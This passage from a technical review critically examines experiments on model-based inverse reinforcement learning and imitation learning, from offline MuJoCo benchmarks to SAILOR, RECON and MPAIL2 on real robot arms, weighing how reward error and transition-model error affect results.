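The transition models also differed in the impossible moves they predicted. In 100 simulated trajectories each, the two-stage learner and BM-IRL with λ = 0.001 made many more diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, than BM-IRL with a larger λ. The two-stage learner's diagonal moves went in roughly random directions, while BM-IRL with a small λ tended to move diagonally towards the goal. This bias towards the goal matches the earlier argument that a model fitted mainly to the expert's choices becomes too optimistic about where those choices lead.

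This is the clearest offline evidence that the way a learner fits its transition model affects the reward it infers, because the demonstrations and the reward update stayed the same. However, Wei and colleagues do not report the real returns of the four policies, and a reward spread over neighbouring cells may reduce them only slightly if it still leads the agent to the corner.

### One demonstration and a million other transitions

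The larger experiments use robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and recordings from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The score is the total true reward per episode, which is not available to the learner during training.

Zeng and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL, their two-stage method, with one, five or ten expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each and one of three transition sets. The medium set contains a million transitions from a half-trained policy. The medium-replay set contains everything recorded while training a policy to a chosen level, and the medium-expert set includes a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The baselines included behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, which matches the expert's occupancy without a transition model. Scores are averaged over six random seeds.

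| Task | Expert trajectories | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 7,690 | 9,313 | 10,812 | 2,799 | −176 | 12,108 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 7,706 | 9,383 | 11,276 | 4,936 | 3,249 | 12,156 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 4,122 | 4,101 | 4,049 | 1,248 | 1,795 | 5,284 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 4,195 | 4,093 | 4,364 | 2,823 | 3,047 | 5,366 |
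| Hopper | 1 | 1,751 | 2,395 | 3,366 | 844 | 2,418 | 3,534 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,461 | 2,890 | 3,351 | 3,237 | 3,443 | 3,513 |

On HalfCheetah with medium transition data, using ten times as many demonstrations raised the score by only 0.2%, while switching to medium-expert data raised it by 41%. The transition data also mattered more than the demonstrations on Hopper, but neither made much difference on Walker2d. Changing the transition data mainly tests the model, but it can also change the learned reward, because the learner fits the reward inside the model.

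Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues chose this to help those two methods, since copying a half-trained policy would usually make a clone worse. But with one demonstration, Offline ML-IRL had at least a thousand times as much data as cloning in the medium and medium-expert comparisons. Its lead could come from the extra transitions, the inferred reward, or both.

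The scores with medium-expert data are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence about the value of inferring a reward, because a classifier trained on the demonstrations might find the expert's transitions in that set, and a clone could then copy up to a million expert actions. The medium results are better evidence. The half-trained HalfCheetah policy scores about 4,700 according to Yue and colleagues and 5,000 according to Ahn and colleagues, and cloning one demonstration scores 2,799. Offline ML-IRL reached 7,690, so it did better than copying either source. The same is true on Walker2d. On Hopper, the half-trained policy scores 1,423 according to Yue and colleagues and 1,789 according to Ahn and colleagues. Offline ML-IRL scored 1,751 with one demonstration, which is between those two figures, and with ten demonstrations it did worse than cloning.

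On Hopper with medium data and five demonstrations, ValueDICE outscores Zeng and colleagues' method by 620 points, or 18% of the expert's score, although they describe the gap as small wherever their method is not the best. The standard deviations are 539 and 717, so six seeds are too few to tell which method is better.

CLARE also does much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. But its HalfCheetah scores with medium and medium-replay data are identical to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, for five and ten demonstrations. This suggests that Zeng and colleagues reused results instead of rerunning CLARE.

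### What lower-quality recordings add

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE, which learns a pessimistic reward inside a learned model, on much smaller datasets. They drew individual transitions at random from D4RL, so 5,000 expert transitions can come from many different episodes. In one experiment, they kept the expert data fixed and added other recordings.

| Task | 5,000 expert | Plus 5,000 random | Plus 5,000 medium | 10,000 expert | Medium policy itself |
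|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 | 4,668 |
| Walker2d | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 4,991 | 3,496 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 | 1,423 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 | 3,969 |

Adding random data did not help much on any task and lowered the HalfCheetah score by about a third, even though random motion obeys the same physics as expert motion. One likely reason is that random actions rarely take the robot to the states an expert visits, where the model has to be accurate. Medium data helped on every task, but on three of the four it brought CLARE only to about the medium policy's own score. Yue and colleagues suggest that medium data help because they contain some good actions and because they cover more states. This experiment cannot separate the two effects, because CLARE both fits its model to these recordings and imitates the behaviour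 in them.

In a further test with 50,000 medium transitions, CLARE's score on HalfCheetah rose from 4,754 with 2,000 expert transitions to 5,207 with 10,000 and 10,930 with 50,000. The two low scores fit Zeng and colleagues' objection that CLARE imitates the wrong policy when expert data are scarce. However, CLARE also scored only 4,975 with 10,000 expert transitions and no medium data, so copying the medium policy cannot be the only cause of the low scores.

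For each task, Yue and colleagues tried three values of u, the threshold that controls CLARE's pessimism, and kept the one with the highest score. On Walker2d with expert and random data, the score was 2,990 at u = 0.6 and 1,083 at u = 0.8. In practice, an offline learner could not choose u this way, because that requires running each policy in the real environment. Tuning affects the other studies too. For example, Wei and colleagues found that Hopper and Walker2d need much longer rollouts than HalfCheetah.

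Yue and colleagues also ran COMBO, an existing pessimistic offline algorithm, inside ordinary min-max IRL. It scored between −525 and 114 on all twelve datasets, which they take as evidence that simply combining the two does not work. But Offline ML-IRL also combines an ordinary reward learner with a pessimistic planner, and it later scored 10,462 on HalfCheetah in Ahn and colleagues' tests with only 20,000 expert transitions. The failure was therefore probably due to Yue and colleagues' particular implementation.

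### Testing the reward apart from the model

A learned reward that compensates for one model's mistakes should work badly with another model, as in the earlier gamble example. To test this, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward with medium-expert data and used it to score every transition in the medium-replay set. They then ran MOPO, the offline algorithm inside their method, on the scored transitions. The resulting policies did about as well as those produced by learning both the reward and the policy on the medium-replay set.

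This is good evidence that the reward was not tied closely to its first transition model. But both datasets come from the same simulated robot, so the models trained on them may share errors, and the test does not cover a change in the physics. It also doesn't measure how much the reward error lowers the policy's score. D4RL includes the true rewards, which Zeng and colleagues hid from the learner. Running MOPO with those rewards on the same transitions would have given the score to compare against.

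Yue and colleagues instead removed the learned model and used soft actor-critic to train a new policy on CLARE's reward in the real simulator. Model error cannot affect this training, although it may already have distorted the reward. The policy learned well, and training was more stable than with the true reward. Yue and colleagues attribute the stability to the reward's pessimism, which penalises risky behaviour. The learned reward is therefore useful for training, but it may not match the true one.

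Ahn and colleagues tested OffSim's reward on HalfCheetah transitions that it had not seen. On a scale from −1 to 1, expert transitions averaged about 1.00, medium ones 0.18 and random ones −0.28, almost the same as on the training data. The reward can therefore recognise expert data reliably. But because the expert average is almost at the maximum, nearly every expert transition must get about the same reward, so the reward can hardly distinguish good expert steps from better ones. The test also uses only real transitions, while the policy trains on predicted ones, and Talvitie showed with a game that a reward fitted to real data can fail on predicted data.

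### Testing the model apart from the reward

Ahn and colleagues also ran the most direct test of a transition model on a simulated robot. They kept OffSim's learned reward fixed and trained policies in two transition models. One was OffSim's own, which spreads its predictions widely, and the other had less spread, as in earlier methods.

| HalfCheetah data | Wide predictions | Narrow predictions |
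|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5,274 | 4,662 |
| Medium and random | 5,437 | 4,882 |
| Expert | 11,215 | 10,483 |
| Expert and random | 11,594 | 10,708 |
| Expert and medium | 11,620 | 11,274 |

The wide model raised the score by 3% to 13%. Ahn and colleagues conclude that wide predictions encourage exploration, but the reward had been trained together with the wide model and may suit it better. A fairer test would also learn a reward with the narrow model and try both rewards in both models. Ahn and colleagues do not report how accurately either model predicts next states, so the gain may not come from a smaller model error. Offline ML-IRL penalises spread, and this result also complicates the case for doing so.

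Wei and colleagues compared simultaneous estimation with two-stage estimation on the three robots, using ten expert trajectories, the same kinds of transition set as Zeng and colleagues, and five seeds. Their two algorithms beat the others in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset and came very close to the best in two more. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better in the ninth, HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. Wei and colleagues suggest that this dataset covers so little of the expert's behaviour that planning against worst-case dynamics became too cautious.

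These results do not show that simultaneous estimation caused the improvement. Wei and colleagues took the baseline scores from the earlier paper, and their algorithms also use a different planner and demonstrations, and no uncertainty penalty. They varied λ only in the small grid. Half of their policy training data was real recorded transitions, so a better transition set could help the policy directly as well as through the model.

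### How far the scores have moved, and the cloning baseline

The OffSim results from October 2025 give a rough idea of progress since the earlier studies. Ahn and colleagues used 20,000 transitions in total, either all of one kind or half expert and half lower-quality, and averaged the results over seven seeds. With expert and medium data, OffSim+ reached 95% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and 106% on both Walker2d and Hopper. Offline ML-IRL had reached 93%, 81% and 95% on the same tasks, respectively, using ten demonstrations and the much larger medium-expert set.

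However, much of the saving in data is not due to OffSim. When Ahn and colleagues ran Offline ML-IRL on 10,000 expert and 10,000 random transitions, it scored 11,116 on HalfCheetah, compared with 11,594 for OffSim+. OffSim or OffSim+ had the highest score on 13 of the 15 datasets, but some leads were tiny (5,274 against 5,270 in one case), and the published scores have no standard deviations. Scores on these three tasks are already so close to the expert's that there is little room to measure further progress.

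The cloning baselines did not improve over the same period. The table shows their scores when they learned from expert data only.

| Experiments | Expert transitions | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 10,000, drawn at random | 242 | 1,666 | 1,436 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 10,000, in ten full trajectories | 4,936 | 2,823 | 3,237 |
| OffSim | 20,000 | 2,290 | 2,566 | 2,795 |

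With the same number of expert transitions, one HalfCheetah clone scored 20 times as much as another. The clones in the 2025 paper had twice as much data as those in the Offline ML-IRL experiments but did worse on every robot. Differences in data sampling, networks and training may explain part of this. A method's large lead over cloning in one of these papers may partly reflect a weak clone.

In the CLARE and OffSim experiments on mixed data, the cloned policies were apparently trained on both expert and lower-quality actions. In the OffSim tests, cloning scored 1 on HalfCheetah with expert and random data. This score is weak evidence about cloning, because an engineer who knew which half was expert would leave out the random half. A better baseline would use the extra recordings without a learned transition model. Yue and colleagues mention one candidate, ORIL, which learns from demonstrations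 and unlabelled recordings, but they did not test it.

The fairest comparison trains every method on only the same expert transitions. In that setting, OffSim scored 11,215 on HalfCheetah and cloning scored 2,290, so extra data cannot explain the lead. Even the best cloning score on HalfCheetah in the table, 4,936, is less than half of OffSim's. IQ-Learn, which infers a reward through a Q function and has no transition model, scored 2,051 on HalfCheetah but 3,615 on Hopper, almost the same as OffSim's 3,637. A learned transition model may therefore have helped a great deal on HalfCheetah, but the Hopper results give little reason to think that one is necessary.

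## Experiments with new trials in simulators and on robots

A learner that can run new trials can test its own predictions. If its transition model predicts that a cup will stick to an open gripper, but in one trial the cup stays on the table, the next round of training corrects the model. The reward function can also be trained to score that failed attempt below the demonstrations.

New trials make comparisons with behaviour cloning harder to interpret, because cloning does not use them. A method can beat a clone because it inferred a good reward, because it learned a good model, or simply because it had new trials to learn from.

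### Three simulated locomotion tasks

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* tests the practical version of MB-AIL, which infers a reward and learns an ensemble of transition models while acting. GAIL and OPT-AIL are adversarial methods that train in the simulator but learn no transition model. Each method received 64 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over three random seeds.

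| Task | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

MB-AIL and OPT-AIL are practically tied on Hopper, and OPT-AIL is slightly ahead on Walker2d. MB-AIL has a large lead only on Humanoid, which has the most joints to control.

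MB-AIL also needed fewer simulator steps to reach its best performance: about 60,000 versus 210,000 for OPT-AIL on Hopper, 120,000 versus 320,000 on Walker2d, and 90,000 versus 220,000 on Humanoid. The Hopper and Walker2d comparisons are fair measures of efficiency because the two methods' final scores are similar. On Humanoid the scores are very different, so the step counts understate MB-AIL's advantage.

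The cloning scores are less informative. With 64 demonstrations, the Walker2d clone reached 58% of its expert's score, while the clone that Zeng and colleagues trained on ten demonstrations reached 53% of its expert's. The first clone's network had two layers of 256 units. When Li, Zhou and Zhang gave MB-AIL's policy a network of that size, its score fell from 4,170 to 705. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only to 4,110.

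They take this as evidence that rewards are simpler than policies. Under their theory, inferring a reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed only if that is true. But the clone scored 2,697 on Walker2d with a network of the same size, so a network that size can represent a much better policy than one that scores 705. At least part of the drop must therefore come from the training.

### Correcting a cloned plan at every step

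Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, keep the cloned policy and use a reward and a world model to correct it. Their system, SAILOR, has four learned parts:

- The base policy is a clone that proposes the next eight actions. It is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.
- The world model compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes it.
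- The reward model scores latent states. Its training raises the scores of states from the demonstrations and lowers those of states from the robot's own trials.
- The critic estimates the return beyond the eighth step. It consists of five networks, and SAILOR subtracts a penalty when they disagree.

Suppose the clone is about to close the gripper 2 cm to the left of the cup's handle. SAILOR draws 256 random corrections to the eight actions, adds each to the clone's plan and runs the results through the world model. Each corrected plan gets the score

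Σ γʰ · reward(zₕ) for h = 0 to 7, plus γ⁸ · critic(z₈)

where zₕ is the predicted latent state after h steps. Plans that close on air should score badly, and plans that shift the gripper to the right should score well. SAILOR moves the centre of its random draws towards the best corrections and repeats this six times. The robot then carries out only the first action of the final plan, and the search starts again from the new camera images.

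Training has three phases. In the warm start, the clone acts alone for about 20% of the allowed steps, and the world model, reward model and critic train on those trials together with the demonstrations. In the second phase, the full system acts, and it retrains all three after every 3,500 steps. The reward model gets one update for every hundred updates of the world model, so that the critic can keep up with changes in the reward model. The third phase, expert iteration, takes place after every tenth round of the second. SAILOR recomputes the best action for each state in its 64 latest trials and trains the clone to copy those actions, so the clone learns corrections that previously required a search.

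Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a can into a bin, opening a door and fitting a tool into a slot. For each task they used three sizes of demonstration set, which ranged from 1–5 recordings for the door to 50–100 for the hardest tasks. They measured success over 50 attempts with each of three seeds. SAILOR beat the diffusion policy on every task at every set size, and the gaps were particularly large when there were few demonstrations.

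On three of the tasks, the diffusion policy was trained on up to 200 demonstrations, which the SAILOR paper describes as 5 to 10 times as many as SAILOR had. Its success rate stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's. This is good evidence that more recordings of the same kind cannot easily replace trials. It is weaker evidence about the value of inferring a reward, because the diffusion policy had no trials, while SAILOR had between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, or roughly 500 to 3,300 full-length episodes depending on the task.

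A second baseline, which did get trials, learned a reward in the same way but used reinforcement learning to update the diffusion policy directly, without a world model. It still performed worse than SAILOR, even with five times as many steps. This comparison is better evidence that the world model helps, although SAILOR also searches before each action and the two reward models use different image encoders.

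In ablations that removed one part of the training at a time, SAILOR performed worse without the warm start, without expert iteration and without expert data in the world model's training. Removing the expert data affects the transition model most directly. Including it improved early results on a task in which the robot pokes a cube with a tool, and it improved the final success rate on a task with a cereal box. But SAILOR's reward model scores the latent states that the world model produces, so a worse world model can also distort the reward.

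### Searching harder against a learned reward

A planner that tries more plans is more likely to find one whose high score is an error. To test for this, Jain and colleagues trained SAILOR with 256 candidate corrections and then varied the number at test time. Success increased up to 256 candidates and did not fall even at 2,048. They conclude that SAILOR is robust to reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a learned reward.

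However, scoring eight times as many candidates only modestly increases the planner's opportunity to exploit errors. If each plan's score contains an independent, normally distributed error, the largest error averages about 2.8 standard deviations among 256 plans and about 3.4 among 2,048, only about a fifth more. SAILOR also searches near a cloned plan, looks only eight steps ahead and penalizes states on which its critics disagree. A planner that searched freely over long plans would be a harder test. The experiment also cannot show whether the planner was already exploiting some errors at 256 candidates, since no run used the true reward for comparison.

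### Why a cautious policy collects the wrong data

Two earlier methods established the pattern of learning to imitate inside a world model while also acting in the environment. V-MAIL (Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, 2021) trains the policy adversarially on imagined trajectories and uses real trials mainly to improve the model. CMIL (Victor Kolev and colleagues, 2024) adds pessimism by lowering the reward wherever the models in an ensemble disagree.

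Chen and colleagues point out that CMIL's caution limits the new data, because the policy that avoids uncertain states also collects that data. If it always grips the cup in the centre, it records only more centred grips, and the model never learns what happens after an off-centre one. In use, a delayed command or a worn joint can still push the gripper off-centre, and their proof showed that low error on ordinary data then guarantees nothing about recovery.

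Seeking out every uncertain state is not the answer either. Throwing the cup across the room would produce plenty of new data, but an imitator has no use for it. Chen and colleagues therefore look for states that are uncertain and from which the current policy can still get back to expert-like behaviour. Their method, RECON, trains two policies in one world model:

main policy's reward = D − 10 · U

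explorer's reward = D + 10 · U · G

D is the score from a discriminator, a network trained to tell expert from learner. U is the disagreement among ten transition models, and G measures recoverability on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute G, RECON runs the main policy for five imagined steps from the final state of one of the explorer's imagined trajectories. It then compares the best discriminator score in the last three of those steps with the main policy's usual score. G is 0.5 if the two are equal, 0.88 if that best score is 0.1 higher, and 0.12 if it is 0.1 lower.

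During training, the explorer takes over for 15 periods of ten steps in each episode. In a 500-step episode, it therefore acts for 150 steps and the main policy acts for the other 350. Data from both train the shared model, but only the main policy is used after training.

CMIL is the natural comparison because its policy has the same reward formula as RECON's main policy. The table gives their results on eight simulated tasks over three seeds, first under normal conditions and then with actions delayed by one or two steps. Neither method was trained with these delays. The first two rows are returns and the others are success rates. The last column shows how much lower or higher RECON's model error was than CMIL's when predicting 15 steps of expert data.

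| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed | Change in model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 | −20% |
| Walker Run | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 | −17% |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% | −21% |
| Faucet Close | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% | −7% |
| Handle Press | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% | −24% |
| Hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% | 0% |
| U-Maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% | 0% |
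| PointMaze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% | −38% |

Chen and colleagues also tested random noise in the actions and a group of other disturbances, such as sudden pushes and changes in mass or friction. Including the tests with delayed actions, RECON did better in 19 of the 24 comparisons under disturbance and worse in four. Some figures look unreliable. For example, RECON's success rate with the hammer was ten times higher with delayed actions than without.

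The gains in success do not closely match the improvements in the model's accuracy. Model error fell by 24% on Handle Press, where success dropped slightly, and by only 7% on Faucet Close, where success more than doubled. One reason may be that error averaged over expert data is a poor measure of the model's accuracy in the few states that determine whether an attempt succeeds.

For PointMaze, Chen and colleagues measured the error separately at different distances from the expert's path. CMIL had collected little data near the path around one turn, and its policy often drifted into the wall there. RECON spent more of its exploration close to the path and less far away, and its model was more accurate in all the regions measured. This supports the argument about data collection, but each method's error is a distance between that method's own latent states, so a world model whose latent states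 are closer together would have a lower error without predicting any better.

Without G in the explorer's reward, learning was about as fast at first, but later results were worse, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze. Uncertainty alone was therefore a poor way to choose which data to collect.

### Learning on real robot arms

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to real robots. Their method, MPAIL2, receives camera and joint-sensor recordings from a demonstration, but not the actions. It learns a world model, a reward, a value function and a policy from scratch as the robot practises. Like SAILOR, it plans by scoring hundreds of candidate action sequences in the world model, but most of its candidates do not come from a policy.

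One robot arm pushed a block past a line and put a mug on a plate, and another picked up a small block and placed it beyond a line. The two block tasks had ten demonstrations each, and the mug task had 15. Han and colleagues trained every method three times per task and tested it over 50 attempts. They saved the learner every ten episodes and report results for both the best saved version and the last one.

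| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Without planner, best | Without planner, last | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block push | 100% | 62% | 64% | 34% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 2% | 34% |

Training produced the best versions after an average of about 100 episodes of pushing, 140 of picking and placing, and 150 with the mug. Learning to pick and place took under 40 minutes, including the time to put the block back. The behavior-cloning baseline was a diffusion policy that, unlike MPAIL2, had access to the demonstrated actions.

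On pick and place with a real arm, the clone often missed the block and then went through the rest of the motion with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about ten minutes it began to go back and try again. It learned to do this without demonstrations of retrying or a hand-written reward for it. Learning a reward and a model should make this kind of recovery possible.

Han and colleagues chose the best versions by testing every saved version and counting successes, so the results for those versions overstate the method's performance. A user without such tests would probably have to keep the last version. Judged by its last version, MPAIL2 still clearly beats the clone on pick and place, but it ties with the clone on the mug task and loses on block pushing. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical rule for when to stop training.

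Two baselines without a world model never succeeded on the real arms. One was an adversarial method with a learned reward. The other, a reinforcement learning method called RLPD, received the demonstrated actions and either a hand-designed reward or a person's labels during training. Giving the learner a reward was therefore not enough for it to succeed within this number of trials. RLPD might do better with more practice or with a pretrained image network, as in earlier successful uses.

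Han and colleagues also tested whether the robot could reuse what it had learned. After learning to push a block one way, the robot reached 90% success at pushing it the other way within 60 episodes, compared with 88% after 140 episodes when starting from scratch. Keeping only the image encoder and transition model, and learning a new reward, worked about as well as keeping everything. This fits the argument that tasks with the same physics can share a transition model. But the advantage did not hold in the last saved versions, where the robot that had started from scratch succeeded 80% of the time and the one that had reused its networks succeeded 64% of the time.

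### Separating reward error from model error

The clearest way to measure the two errors would be to train a policy with each of the four combinations of learned or true reward and learned or true transitions. This is possible in a simulator, but none of these studies reports all four. Several narrower tests hold either the reward or the transitions nearly fixed.

In a simulated version of block pushing, Han and colleagues compared two rewards that differed only in their input. The usual reward scored a change from one observed state to the next, and the variant scored a state and an action. Late in training, the usual reward's scores for the robot's episodes had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the true return, while the variant's had a correlation of zero. The robot succeeded equally often with both, so the variant's much lower accuracy caused no measurable loss on this task.

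RLPD and the adversarial baseline also share most of their design, but RLPD uses a hand-designed reward and the baseline learns its reward. In simulated block pushing with exact positions as input, RLPD succeeded 60% of the time at the end of training and the baseline 25%. With camera images as input, RLPD never succeeded and the baseline succeeded 59% of the time. The hand-designed reward was therefore not always better, though RLPD also uses the demonstrations differently, which may have affected the results.

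Li, Zhou and Zhang also used the 81-cell grid from their misspecification test to vary the class of rewards. The table-based learner had one demonstration, and moves succeeded 65% of the time. It gave a reward of 1 to the expert's state-action pairs and 0 to all others, and shared these values within square blocks of cells. It did about as well as cloning when every cell had its own reward, and came close to the best possible score when the blocks were four cells wide. The smaller reward class helped because it spread information from the demonstration to neighbouring cells. Sharing rewards this way would add misspecification in a task where neighbouring cells need different rewards.

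The most direct measurement of model error comes from one of the real block-pushing runs. Han and colleagues compared the reward of each state the robot reached with the reward of the state the model had predicted. They scored both with the same learned reward, so the difference is due to the model alone. It was 7% of the reward's normal spread within an episode for predictions one step ahead, and 43% for predictions seven steps ahead, the planner's full horizon. Talvitie's bound for planning in a flawed model adds up the same kind of difference, but uses the true reward for the real states.

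The planner can also lower the success rate. Han and colleagues took saved versions of MPAIL2 from simulated block pushing and ran each with and without its planner, leaving the reward and the model unchanged. After 200 rounds of training, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with the planner and 36% with the policy alone. After 500 rounds, it succeeded 34% of the time with the planner and 63% with the policy alone. The reward agreed with the true return as well as before, so the planner's decline was not due to exploitation of the reward, though it could easily be mistaken for that. The decline came from the search, which averages its best plans. If one good plan passed a cup on the left and another passed it on the right, their average would run into the cup.

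The reward and the transition model in these systems share a representation, so a poor representation can damage both, which makes their errors hard to separate. MPAIL2 normally trains its image encoder only to make the next latent state predictable. In a last test, Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward and value errors, and the latent states of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training in four of five seeds. The reward function then no longer separated the expert's behavior from the robot's, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

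### What simulators leave untested

In a simulator, practice takes only computing time. SAILOR uses up to 500,000 steps, which would take about 13.5 hours of continuous motion on the real block-pushing robot, at roughly ten actions per second. Someone would also have to put the objects back after every episode. Han and colleagues reset the objects by hand, but for far fewer episodes.

Failures in simulation also do no damage. A simulated humanoid can fall thousands of times, and RECON's explorer can spend 30% of an episode looking for uncertain states. On a real arm, reaching those states may mean breaking objects such as a cup. RECON's only protection is its estimate of whether it can recover from a state, which comes from the same model that lacks data on those states. The real arms moved within a small, fixed workspace for safety, so even that study did not test whether a learner can explore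 safely by itself.

Simulated results may not predict the gap between methods on real hardware. In pick and place, MPAIL2 reached 58% and the clone 47% in simulation, but 82% and 12% on the real arm. In block pushing, the gap shrank from 82% against 32% in simulation to 100% against 94% on hardware. The real tasks had about a third as many demonstrations and different friction and delays. Real pick and place also used a different arm, so the changes in the gap cannot be traced to a single cause.
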